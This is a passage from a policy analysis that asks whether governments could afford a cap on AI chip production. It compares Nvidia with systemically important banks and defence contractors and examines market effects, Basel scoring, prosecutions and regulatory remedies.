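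In the model, AI revenue falls by only 2 per cent in the first year of the pause, to $911 billion, but it would otherwise have risen by 63 per cent. Share prices drop mostly because investors stop expecting that growth, which is also why the length of the pause makes little difference. The S&P 500 falls 27.5 per cent if the pause lasts one year and 29.6 per cent if it lasts four, so a government that announced a shorter pause to limit the damage would barely reduce the fall on the day of the announcement.

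The model assumes that without a pause investors would expect economic growth to reach 30 per cent a year by 2040, and that shares aren't in a bubble beforehand. Most investors probably expect much less growth. In the model, the S&P 500 falls by between 19 and 36 per cent, depending on how much the economy relies on AI and how much AI's value depends on new training runs. The author calls some of the assumptions "fairly arbitrary", so the figures are more useful for showing which factors matter than as a forecast. The model also leaves out limits on chip production, and including them would make the fall in semiconductor shares larger.

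Companies' spending depends on high expectations too. Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculated that if companies expect only to break even on their latest AI investments, they must expect productivity to rise to about 2.7 times its present level. Others doubt that companies will recover the money. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If investors came to share these doubts, a later pause would lower expectations less, but it would probably come in a weaker economy.

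### Would a government accept the loss?

The argument that a cap is infeasible starts from these figures. Share prices would fall on the day of the announcement, while the disaster the cap prevented would never happen, so voters would see only the losses. Opponents would blame every later economic problem on the cap. When shares fell on 5 November 2026, Trump blamed the Democrats' election victories, and MacCarthy and Klaus pointed out that AI shares had been falling for weeks before the vote. Barnett adds that people will rely more on AI over time, that companies will lobby against limits, and that investors are already building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. A country that stopped alone would also lose its lead. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

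Governments have accepted losses this large before. In February and March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell by about a third in five weeks. American output shrank by about 8 per cent in the second quarter, and more than 20 million people lost their jobs in April. Governments still closed businesses and schools, and spent trillions of dollars supporting people and companies. In February 1942 the US government stopped civilian car production, then one of the country's largest industries, and gave the factories military orders.

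Both cases show that a government can shut down a large industry when it thinks the danger is great enough, and that it usually pays for the damage. A government that capped chip production could compensate Nvidia and its suppliers, or buy chips for permitted uses such as medical research. This would be expensive but much cheaper than the American response to Covid-19.

In 2020, though, people could see the danger as hospitals filled up. Most people, including investors, expected the restrictions to end within months, and the S&P 500 was back at its old peak by August. Investors could not expect such an early end to a treaty that might last for decades, although shares outside AI recover within a year in Bayesian Investor's model.

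Supporters of a cap answer that the danger justifies the cost even for a purely self-interested government. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium serves a state's interests once the expected harm from losing control of AI is high enough, and that surveys and government actions since 2023 show this perceived harm rising. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would hurt industry and financial markets and that no government is ready to sign it. They propose starting with measures such as sharing information. A cap would also be easier to accept if people could keep using existing AI, since most workers and companies would lose only future improvements.

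A cap is hard to time. Barnett argues that governments need to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because no country can prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. But governments tend to accept large losses only after something has gone badly wrong. A cap may therefore need an accident serious enough to frighten voters but not so serious that the cap comes too late. Something similar happens in Bayesian Investor's scenario, where governments act in late 2027 after job losses and alarming accidents.

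## Comparison with too-big-to-fail banks

Banks are the best-studied case of companies that governments are afraid to let fail. Regulators use a formula to identify the banks whose failure would do the most damage, and apply special rules to them. Nvidia is much less likely to fail the way a bank does, because its shareholders could absorb very large losses before anyone else lost money. Nvidia is more like a large bank when a government wants to punish it. American prosecutors were lenient with a large bank in 2012, partly because they feared the economic consequences, and they could face the same problem with Nvidia.

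### How a failing bank spreads harm

A bank borrows money that it may have to repay at any moment and lends it out for years. Take a bank with $100 of loans and bonds, $92 of deposits and $8 of shareholders' money. If it has to sell assets in a hurry, it might get 90 cents on the dollar. To pay out $36 of deposits, it must then sell $40 of assets, and the $4 loss uses up half of the shareholders' money. Once depositors have withdrawn $72, the shareholders' money is gone, and any further loss falls on the remaining depositors. A depositor who expects others to withdraw therefore has reason to withdraw first, so a bank can suffer a run even if its loans are sound.

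When a large bank fails, its customers can't reach their accounts, so companies miss payroll and bill payments. The bank's forced sales and unpaid debts pass losses on to other banks and can start runs on them too. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, an American money market fund that held $785 million of its debt could no longer repay investors in full. Investors then pulled out of similar funds, and sound companies that borrowed from those funds had trouble raising cash.

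Nvidia is much less exposed to a run than a bank because it has no depositors. When a shareholder sells, the money comes from the buyer, and Nvidia's cash doesn't change. At the end of July 2026 Nvidia had $1 billion of debt due within a year and $56.6 billion in cash and marketable debt securities. The nearest thing to a run would be customers cancelling orders while suppliers still expected payment, and that would take months. Chips already in data centres would also keep working if Nvidia failed, whereas a failed bank's payments can stop the same day.

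Linked debts are the exception. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of an OpenAI affiliate's lease and power payments for data centres in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia pays only if the tenant defaults, and the guarantees start in phases from Nvidia's 2029 financial year. In return, the site will host Nvidia equipment almost exclusively. Smaller guarantees bring the total to $108.5 billion.

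Nvidia also promises some smaller cloud companies that it will pay for a minimum share of a data centre's capacity, which reassures their banks. It takes a cut of the rent above that share. A lender who relies on this promise is exposed to Nvidia, and Nvidia is exposed to the cloud company, although Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, correctly told Fortune (2026), "We're not making loans".

### Moral hazard

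Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. If lenders expect the government to rescue a bank, they charge it less interest and watch it less closely. A bank that borrows $100 billion at 4.5 per cent instead of 5 saves $500 million a year, which it can spend on growing larger. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the international standard for such banks, adds that the expectation of support makes trouble more likely.

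Nvidia could gain little from cheaper borrowing. It has $33.4 billion of debt, so an interest rate half a percentage point lower would save it about $170 million a year, which is what it earned in about six hours of the latest quarter.

A government can also rescue a company from a rule, and this could matter more. If Nvidia's directors expected officials to soften any restriction that hurt its shares, they would have less reason to prepare for one. They could, for example, commit to buying more from suppliers, which would make the next restriction more damaging and officials more likely to soften it. Nvidia's supply commitments more than doubled from $119 billion in one quarter of 2026, but a shortage of memory chips explains this well enough, and there is no evidence that Nvidia was counting on leniency. The White House's help in reinstating Jensen Huang in November gives directors more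 reason to expect leniency in future.

### The Basel score

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulators, scores banks in five categories. Each counts for 20 per cent:

- *size*: everything the bank could lose money on, including loans and guarantees;
- *cross-border activity*: claims and debts outside its home country;
- *interconnectedness*: lending to and borrowing from other financial companies, plus the securities the bank has issued;
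- *substitutability*: how much of the world's payments, safekeeping of investments, underwriting and trading goes through it;
- *complexity*: derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading.

The categories contain thirteen indicators between them. For each one, the score is the bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks, in basis points, or hundredths of a per cent:

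*score = bank's amount ÷ sample total × 10,000*

A bank with 3 per cent of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size, one of five categories that are averaged to give its overall score. A bank with an overall score of at least 130 is systemically important and has to hold extra capital, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* sets the extra capital requirement at 1 per cent of risk-weighted assets for banks with scores of 130 to 229, rising in steps to 3.5 per cent for scores of 530 and above. Risk weighting counts a government bond for less than a business loan. The requirement aims to make the expected damage from a large bank's failure, its probability times its impact, about equal to that from a smaller bank's failure. If a large bank's failure would do three times as much harm, the bank needs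 enough capital to make failure a third as likely.

The 2026 list of global systemically important banks has 29 members, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese business report. JPMorgan Chase is alone in the fourth group, which starts at a score of 430, and the top group is empty. Banks on the list face stricter supervision and rules on how easily authorities could wind them up, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024).

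### Nvidia's score

Nobody scores Nvidia's systemic importance, but a rough calculation is possible from its accounts. The calculation below divides Nvidia's figures by the banks' totals, converted at about $1.15 to the euro. The balance-sheet figures are from July 2026, the guarantees include those from August, and the share value is from mid-November.

| Category | Nearest figures for Nvidia | Score |
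|---|---|---|
| Size | Assets of $320 billion and guarantees of $108.5 billion | 33 |
| Cross-border activity | Unpaid customer bills of $63 billion and liabilities of $91 billion, as if all were foreign | 29 |
| Interconnectedness | Own shares worth $3.9 trillion and bonds of $33 billion; financial lending and borrowing taken as zero | 564 |
| Substitutability | None of the banking services counted | 0 |
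| Complexity | Derivatives of $14 billion, warrants of $0.8 billion, shares in listed companies of $48 billion | 34 |
| **Average** | | **132** |

Nvidia would be just over the cut-off, almost entirely because the Committee counts the market value of a bank's own shares among the securities it has issued. Nvidia's shares were worth about a sixth as much as all the securities issued by the sample banks, and without them its score would be about 20. Its score would have been about 185 at the share price peak on 6 October. By 20 November, at the end of the market's worst week, it would have fallen to about 106, so Nvidia would have dropped off the list just when officials were most worried about it.

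Other choices change the total less. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, and counting all of them as exposures would add about 7 points. Treating Nvidia's $48 billion of stakes in private companies as hard to value would add about 37 points. Including Nvidia in the banks' totals would subtract about 16.

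Nvidia's zero for substitutability is the most misleading number in the table, because the formula counts only banking services. Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of new AI computing power, and no other designer could replace that within a year, so in the ordinary sense it is less substitutable than any bank. A version of the formula for chip designers would need a different indicator, such as the share of new compute sold.

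The formula also leaves out how likely a company is to fail, because the Committee wanted to measure the damage a failure would do. The omission matters less for banks, since they all run on borrowed money. Nvidia's shareholders' equity, the part of its assets not owed to anyone else, was $229 billion in July, or 71 per cent of its assets. At large banks the share is usually less than 10 per cent. Even if all of Nvidia's assets and guarantees counted in full, the extra capital for its score would be about $4.3 billion, and its equity is more than fifty times that.

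Suppose Nvidia's shareholdings in other companies became worthless, half its customers' bills went unpaid and it had to scrap its whole inventory. It would lose about $162 billion and still have $67 billion of equity. Supply commitments are a bigger danger. If Nvidia also had to pay $78 billion for goods it couldn't use, a fifth of its $390 billion of commitments, it would be insolvent unless profits covered the gap. It can cancel or reschedule some of these agreements, and it earned $65.3 billion in the latest quarter. Nvidia would become insolvent only if demand collapsed or it faced a rule as drastic as a limit on chip production.

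Nvidia's customers are fairly concentrated. Three direct buyers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 per cent of its revenue in the first half of its financial year, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*. Some direct buyers are server makers that pass the chips on, so there may be more final customers than these figures suggest.

### Why American law can't designate Nvidia

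The United States can put companies other than banks under bank-style supervision. Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gives this power to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The Council may act if a company's financial distress, or the nature and scale of its business, could threaten American financial stability. Two-thirds of its voting members, including the secretary, must agree. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and sets stricter standards for it.

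The law covers only companies "predominantly engaged in financial activities", meaning those with at least 85 per cent of their revenue or assets from finance. Nvidia gets 93 per cent of its revenue from data-centre products. Cash, securities and stakes in other companies made up just under half of its assets in July, up from about 43 per cent in January. Many of these holdings probably wouldn't count as financial under the law, and even if they all did, they would fall far short of 85 per cent.

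A financing subsidiary could qualify for designation even if its parent didn't. General Electric made jet engines and turbines, but the Council designated its lending arm, GE Capital, in 2013. GE then sold most of that business, and the Council lifted the designation in 2016. If Nvidia moved its guarantees and stakes into a separate company, the Council could consider designating that company. Nvidia has no reason to make that move, and the Council can't order it just to make supervision easier.

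The Council designated only four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and GE Capital. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, overturned its designation. Collyer found that the Council had ignored its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial distress. The Council had also refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government dropped its appeal in 2018, and by the end of that year none of the four designations remained. From 2019 until 2023, the Council's guidance required it to assess both the likelihood of distress and the cost of designation.

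The ruling would matter if Congress extended section 113 to chip designers. Nvidia's lawyers would have a strong case that a company with so much equity is very unlikely to fail. Nvidia's importance to the economy comes mostly from what investors and customers expect of it, which a law about financial distress doesn't cover.

### A bank that became systemic over a weekend

Silicon Valley Bank was the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States, with $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Its Basel score for size would have been about 19, and no regulator had listed it as systemic. A 2018 law had exempted banks of its size from some of the stricter rules.

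Silicon Valley Bank had put customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on selling some of them and tried to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after that, when regulators closed the bank. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit of $250,000 per customer. Many belonged to technology start-ups that needed the money for wages.

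Normally the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, has to resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its fund least. The law allows an exception for systemic risk if the boards of the Corporation and the Federal Reserve agree, along with the Treasury secretary, who must consult the president. They invoked it on Sunday 12 March and protected every depositor. Shareholders lost their investment, and the top managers lost their jobs.

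The officials decided that the bank was systemic because of the state of the market that weekend. They were worried about other banks with similar depositors, a risk that no formula would have captured. Officials would probably decide a chip designer's status in the same way. A 10 per cent fall in Nvidia's sales might pass almost unnoticed in a strong year, but frighten them when lenders were already refusing to finance data centres.

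No standing law would let officials protect Nvidia as quickly as they can protect banks. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has had to open its emergency lending to a broad group of borrowers, and it can't design a programme to save one company. The best precedent is the rescue of the car makers General Motors and Chrysler. In December 2008, after Congress failed to pass a separate bill, President Bush used a fund meant for financial institutions. The government eventually put about $80 billion into the car industry and got back all but roughly $10 billion. That fund has closed, so a rescue of Nvidia would probably need a vote in Congress. Officials in a hurry would find it much easier to delay or waive a rule, which usually wouldn't need a vote.

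### Too big to jail

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that its weak controls had let drug cartels launder at least $881 million through its American business. It agreed to pay $1.9 billion, about five weeks of its pre-tax profit. The Justice Department filed charges but put them on hold for five years while a monitor checked the bank's reforms. It then had the charges dismissed, and nobody at HSBC went to prison over the laundering.

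In March 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some institutions had grown so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them", because charges might harm the national or even the world economy. Holder later said that people had misread the remark, and that no bank was too big to prosecute.

*Too Big to Jail*, a July 2016 report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, found that the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecuting HSBC, and that senior officials had overruled it for fear of the effect on the financial system. British officials had also warned Washington about the consequences. The staff were investigating a Democratic administration in an election year, so their judgments of motive warrant some caution. But they drew on internal government records, and the main finding fits what Holder had said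 in public.

Prosecutors had a reason to be careful. In 2002 they charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with obstructing justice over the collapse of its client Enron. Clients left, the firm had to stop auditing public companies after it was convicted, and about 28,000 Americans lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm could not be saved.

Later cases suggest that a conviction doesn't have to destroy a company. In May 2015 JPMorgan Chase, Barclays, the Royal Bank of Scotland and Citigroup's main banking company pleaded guilty to conspiring to manipulate currency markets. All four stayed in business, partly because regulators waived some of the penalties that would have applied automatically. A waiver couldn't have restored Andersen's main asset, its reputation for honesty.

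The comparison is hypothetical for Nvidia, since the Justice Department has reported no evidence of wrongdoing by the company. If evidence appeared, Nvidia's position would be more like JPMorgan's than Andersen's, because customers buy its chips for their performance. After a conviction under the export laws, BIS may, but need not, withdraw a company's export rights for up to ten years. Prosecutors could therefore charge Nvidia without shutting down its exports. They could announce this in advance, which would calm investors but deter the company less.

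The government has also imposed a lasting punishment on a systemic bank. After Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, the Federal Reserve barred the bank in February 2018 from growing beyond the roughly $1.95 trillion of assets it held at the end of 2017. The shares fell about 9 per cent on the next trading day, when the S&P 500 fell 4 per cent. The limit stayed until June 2025. Because the bank could still serve its existing customers, the Federal Reserve never had to choose between lifting the penalty and causing a crisis. BIS could copy this by holding Nvidia's licensed sales in a region at the previous year's level until it fixed its controls. That would be expensive for Nvidia, whose sales are doubling every year, but would hardly disturb customers in other regions.

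### Did the reforms work?

The special rules for systemic banks date from November 2011, when the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published measures against systemic risk and moral hazard, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). Ten years later, the FSB evaluated the rules and found that systemic banks' capital ratios had roughly doubled, that the reforms had brought net benefits to society, and that lending to the economy hadn't noticeably suffered. Large banks' interest-rate advantage had shrunk since the crisis but hadn't disappeared, and governments still sometimes used public money for failing banks.

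The Board was judging its own policy, with data mostly from calm years. The hardest test came in March 2023, when customers pulled their money out of Credit Suisse, which had been on the list of systemically important banks from the start. Its regulators had a plan for winding it up, and its capital was above the minimum, but the Swiss government instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with a guarantee of up to 9 billion francs against losses and a great deal of central bank lending. Holders of 16 billion francs of special bonds lost everything, while shareholders received 3 billion. Capital and planning gave the authorities more choices than they had in 2008, but the government still stepped in.

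### Which remedies carry over

A minimum capital ratio would not constrain Nvidia, which already has far more equity relative to its assets than any bank. Limits on payouts and guarantees would be more useful. Nvidia reported that it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter and that its board has authorized another $227.3 billion of buybacks, almost exactly the company's entire equity in July. A rule could limit buybacks while supply commitments exceed equity, so that Nvidia would have more cash if compute restrictions cut its sales.

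Bank regulators also limit how much a bank can lose on any one customer, usually to 25 per cent of its core capital. Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's affiliate is capped at 46 per cent of Nvidia's July equity. The full amount won't be at risk for years and Nvidia's equity is growing fast, so the comparison exaggerates the danger. Still, such a limit would stop one developer's failure from threatening Nvidia and make it easier for officials to regulate that developer.

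*Living wills* are plans that large banks write for their own orderly failure. Nvidia needs such a plan less than a bank does, because a manufacturer can keep operating while it reorganises its debts in an American bankruptcy court, as General Motors did in 2009. But customers depend on Nvidia for software updates, spare parts and the keys that sign its firmware. Nvidia could deposit copies of the keys and essential designs with a trusted party, so that chips would stay secure and location checks would keep working whatever happened to the company.

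The *stress tests* that accompany bank capital rules carry over better. Each year the Federal Reserve calculates what large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. BIS or the Treasury could ask Nvidia to estimate the effects of losing all sales to South-East Asia, or of new chip sales halving for two years. Officials would then know before a crisis which restrictions the company could survive, instead of relying on its warnings during one.

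The largest American banks have *resident examiners*, government staff who work full-time on one bank and can see its internal records. A similar team at Nvidia could read order books and customer checks, and might have asked about Megaspeed earlier. Twenty examiners at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year, about 2 per cent of BIS's budget. They would also need the power to hold up licences until Nvidia dealt with what they found. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks, and hadn't forced it to fix them.

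*Orderly succession* is the easiest remedy to adopt and one of the most useful. Regulators expect the boards of large banks to have replacements ready, and can remove executives who break the law. Investors' reaction to Huang's resignation makes that threat hard to believe at Nvidia. Preparation can help, as it did at Apple. Tim Cook had run the company during Steve Jobs's medical leaves, and when Jobs resigned in August 2011 the shares fell less than 1 per cent the next day. Nvidia's board could name a successor and let that person run the company for a few weeks each year. Prosecutors and regulators could then treat Huang as they would any other executive.

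*Break-up* is the most drastic remedy, and American regulators have never used it on a systemic bank. Dodd-Frank lets the Federal Reserve order a bank to sell businesses if the bank poses a "grave threat" to financial stability and the Council agrees by a two-thirds vote. In 2010 the Senate voted 61 to 33 against a proposal to limit the size of banks.

Splitting Nvidia into two chip designers wouldn't protect the stock market much, because both companies would sell to the same customers and their shares would fall together if AI spending fell. It would help enforcement, though. BIS could bar one company from exporting while the other kept supplying data centres, so the threat of a full cut-off would become believable again. But regulators would have two companies to watch, and two sellers competing for the same foreign buyers might check them less carefully. A break-up would also take a long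 time. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and the company's break-up took effect in 1984.

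## Comparison with defence contractors and with Samsung

The American military depends on a handful of companies for its aircraft, missiles and ships. The government still checks their costs, puts inspectors in their factories and decides which countries they may sell to, but it rarely stops buying from them when they break the law. South Korea has had a similar problem with Samsung Electronics, a chip maker that matters far more to the Korean economy than Nvidia does to the American one. Korean courts sent the head of the company to prison, but one government paroled him and the next pardoned him, both citing the economy.

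### From 51 contractors to five

A prime contractor sells complete weapons systems directly to a defence ministry and manages the subcontractors. In the 1990s the number of American aerospace and defence prime contractors fell from 51 to five, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). The five were Lockheed Martin, Boeing, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, which is now part of RTX.

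The government wanted many of these mergers. Defence budgets fell after the Cold War, and in 1993 the deputy defence secretary, William Perry, told a dinner of chief executives that the Pentagon could not keep all of them in business. It later let merging companies charge some of their restructuring costs to military contracts. The government did not set a limit until 1998, when the Justice Department sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman.

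The long gaps between new weapons also reduced the number of suppliers. A company that loses a competition for a fighter may wait many years for the next one, and few can afford to keep a design team idle for that long. Between 1990 and 2020 the number of American companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 to three, those making surface warships from eight to two, and those making tracked combat vehicles from three to one. The department's count overstates the overall decline a little, because its list of rocket suppliers leaves out SpaceX, which launched an American spy satellite in 2017.

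The Department of Defense said that studies had found no strong link between the mergers and higher prices. This may be because the government rarely relies on competition to set the price of a major weapon. Companies compete for only 15 to 40 per cent of its spending on major weapons and their upkeep.

### How the state controls companies it can't replace

When only one company can supply a weapon, the buyer bases the price on the company's costs. The company certifies what the weapon costs to make, auditors can check the figures, and the two sides negotiate a profit. If a missile costs $1 million and they agree on a 10 per cent profit, the price is $1.1 million. If the company overstates the cost as $1.2 million, it gets $1.32 million, and has to return the extra $220,000 if anyone finds out.

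The government can insist on this because it is the main customer. It accounted for 72 per cent of Lockheed Martin's 2025 sales, according to the company's annual report, *Form 10-K*. Lockheed Martin has to follow special accounting rules and get official approval for its purchasing and estimating systems. The government can cancel a contract at any time if it pays for the work already done. If work starts before the two sides agree on a price, the government can set the price itself.

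The Defense Contract Management Agency, which keeps inspectors inside the largest defence plants, had more than 10,000 staff in 2024, over sixteen times as many as BIS has in total. Defence companies need the State Department's permission to export weapons, just as Nvidia needs permission from BIS to export its best chips to many countries.

In January 2026 President Trump used the government's buying power to limit payments to shareholders. His executive order, *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026), in the Federal Register, opens by banning dividends and share buybacks "effective immediately" at contractors that deliver late or invest too little, but its enforcement sections rely mostly on contracts. The defence secretary must write into every new contract a ban on buybacks and dividends during periods of poor performance, and a power to cap executives' salaries. A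 president probably couldn't impose such terms on Nvidia, because the government buys too little from it.

### Debarment and its waivers

Debarment excludes a company from new federal contracts, generally for up to three years. Suspension does the same while an investigation or court case is under way. Officials may impose a discretionary debarment or suspension only to protect the government's interests (Congressional Research Service, 2012). They may sign an agreement with the company instead, or let it finish its existing contracts.

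Debarment is weakest against companies that the military can't replace. The federal purchasing rules let the head of an agency give a barred company a contract for a "compelling reason" (FAR, *9.405 Effect of listing*, 2026). The Pentagon's supplement to those rules gives examples, and the first is that only the barred company can supply what the agency needs (DFARS, *209.405 Effect of listing*, 2025).

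A criminal conviction doesn't automatically exclude a company from federal contracts either. Since 2012 Congress has barred agencies from contracting with companies convicted of a federal felony in the previous 24 months, according to the legal site Mondaq. But the ban doesn't apply if an agency has considered debarment and decided that the government doesn't need further protection.

### Boeing's rockets, 2003 to 2005

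In 1998 the Air Force awarded 19 satellite launches to Boeing and seven to Lockheed Martin. The Air Force later found that Boeing had held confidential Lockheed documents during the competition. Boeing first led the Air Force to believe it had two sets of documents, then admitted to two boxes. It actually had eight boxes with 24,500 pages, according to an Air Force memo described in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing’s Misconduct Is Detailed in Memo*.

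On 24 July 2003 the Air Force suspended three of Boeing's rocket units and three former employees. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AF announces Boeing inquiry results* (2003), it also moved seven launches to Lockheed Martin and disqualified Boeing from three more. AFP's *Pentagon suspends 1 billion dollars worth of Boeing contracts* (2003) put Boeing's loss at about $1 billion.

The Air Force waived the suspension within weeks, and again on 30 September, when it gave Boeing the launch of a spy satellite from California. According to U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific's *AIR FORCE AWARDS FINAL EELV BUY II* (2003), a copy of the Air Force's announcement, no other company could launch the satellite at the time. Lockheed Martin had no suitable launch pad on the West Coast. The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (2003) reported that the Air Force had agreed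 to help Lockheed Martin build one for $220 million, but that it would not be ready in time.

The suspension was still a real penalty. Officials had expected it to last two or three months, but it lasted 20, the longest for any major defence contractor, according to Jablonski's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*. When the Air Force lifted it in March 2005, Boeing had to accept a retired general, George Babbitt, as an outside compliance officer reporting to the Air Force. The Air Force could also reinstate the suspension if Boeing was indicted or convicted, or if new evidence emerged.

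Helping Lockheed Martin build a launch pad was the best part of the Air Force's response, because it made the next suspension easier to enforce. The government undid much of this work in 2006, when it let Boeing and Lockheed Martin combine their rocket businesses in a joint venture. The venture had almost no competition for large military launches until the Air Force certified SpaceX in 2015.

Officials could reduce their dependence on Nvidia in a similar way, and rival chips already exist. But the switch would be slow, because rivals need the same scarce memory and factory capacity, and customers would have to adapt their software.

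### The 737 MAX case

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved software that could push the plane's nose down. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, because two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation safety regulator, about this software. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a charge while the company meets certain conditions, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of that was a criminal penalty. The rest was compensation, with $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' beneficiaries.

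In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Four months later the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December over the terms for choosing the monitor.

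The delay helped Boeing (Fortune, 2025). The company and the government had to negotiate again, the administration changed, and by May 2025 the government was no longer seeking a guilty plea or pursuing the charge. Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to victims' families, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. The penalty equalled about 1.3 days of Boeing's 2024 revenue. The agreement required no independent monitor and let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant.

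Prosecutors justified the deal partly by citing the risk of losing at trial. O'Connor replied that Boeing had already confessed, and wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability", FlightGlobal reported. But he had no power to refuse the government's request, so he dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026, noting in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

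No public evidence shows that prosecutors were lenient because the military needs Boeing, but the government didn't let the criminal charge affect its purchases. On 21 March 2025 Trump chose Boeing to build the F-47, the Air Force's next fighter, and four days later Judge O'Connor set a trial date. The Pentagon can suspend a contractor on the basis of a criminal charge alone, but it had not suspended Boeing.

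The FAA was much tougher than the prosecutors. It grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019, and Boeing stopped making the plane for several months in 2020. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said Boeing's troubles could take as much as half a percentage point off American growth that year, but the FAA did not end the grounding early. After the panel blew out, it capped production at 38 planes a month until October 2025.

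Regulators abroad had grounded the plane before the FAA did, and few passengers would have wanted to fly on it. The FAA therefore had more public support than BIS usually does. The episode still shows that an American regulator can keep a costly rule in force against a company the economy depends on, at least after a visible disaster.

### RTX's two settlements

RTX reached two large settlements with different agencies in 2024. In August it agreed to pay the State Department $200 million over 750 alleged violations of the arms export rules between August 2017 and September 2023, Breaking Defense reported. The alleged violations included exports to China, Russia, Iran and Lebanon. RTX had disclosed all of them itself. In a filing, RTX (2024) said most of them occurred because companies it had acquired or merged with had misjudged which goods and data the rules covered.

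The agreement runs for three years. RTX had to pay $100 million in three instalments over two years and spend the other $100 million on specified compliance improvements, according to Export Compliance Daily's *RTX to Pay Record $200M to Settle Alleged Defense Export Control Violations* (2024). It also had to hire an outside compliance officer for at least two years and pay for at least one external audit.

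The October settlement was about fraud and bribery at RTX's subsidiary Raytheon. The table follows the Justice Department's *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Defective Pricing*.

| Offence | What Raytheon did | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud (criminal) | Gave false information to raise the price of Patriot missile systems and a radar contract | $146.8 million penalty |
| False cost data (civil) | Hid its true costs on many contracts between 2009 and 2020 | $428 million, including $111.2 million of compensation from the criminal case |
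| Bribery | Paid a Qatari air force official through sham subcontracts | $230.4 million penalty and $36.7 million forfeited |
| Export violations | Left the bribes out of its export licence applications | $21.9 million |
| Securities violations | The Qatari bribes, pursued separately by the SEC | $124.1 million, of which about $30 million counted towards the sums above |

These payments total about $958 million. Including the August settlement, RTX paid or committed about 1.4 per cent of its 2024 sales. The Justice Department deferred prosecution for three years, required an independent monitor for the same period, and sent the admitted facts to the Pentagon so that officials could consider debarment. RTX kept its right to sell to the government, and in September 2025 the Army gave Raytheon a contract worth up to $5 billion for interceptors that shoot down drones.

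### A consent agreement for a chip firm

The State Department settled with RTX through a consent agreement, in which the company accepts a penalty and outside supervision and the government closes the case without a trial. A similar agreement would suit Nvidia better than a denial order because it wouldn't interrupt the supply of chips. BIS already settles cases in a similar way.

The penalty for Nvidia would have to be larger. RTX's $200 million penalty was about a quarter of a per cent of its 2024 sales, and the same share of Nvidia's sales, annualised from its latest quarter, would be about $1.15 billion. If Nvidia had to spend half of that on checking its customers, that would be more than twice BIS's annual budget.

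The choice of compliance officer matters more than the money. Nvidia's new chief compliance officer reports only within the company, but an officer appointed under a consent agreement should also report to BIS. The officer would need access to Nvidia's sales records and the right to question server makers and distributors. If Nvidia broke the agreement, BIS could freeze its licensed sales in one region, just as the Air Force could have reinstated Boeing's suspension.

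RTX's history is a reason for caution, because both companies that merged to form it had signed consent agreements before. United Technologies signed one in 2012, after a subsidiary supplied engine software for a Chinese attack helicopter. Raytheon signed one in 2013, during the Qatari bribery scheme. These agreements may have made the companies better at finding and reporting their mistakes, but they didn't stop serious wrongdoing.

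BIS would also need evidence of a violation by Nvidia, and the Justice Department has reported none. Without such evidence, BIS could write similar terms into export licences, as it could with location checks.

### Samsung's conviction, parole and pardon

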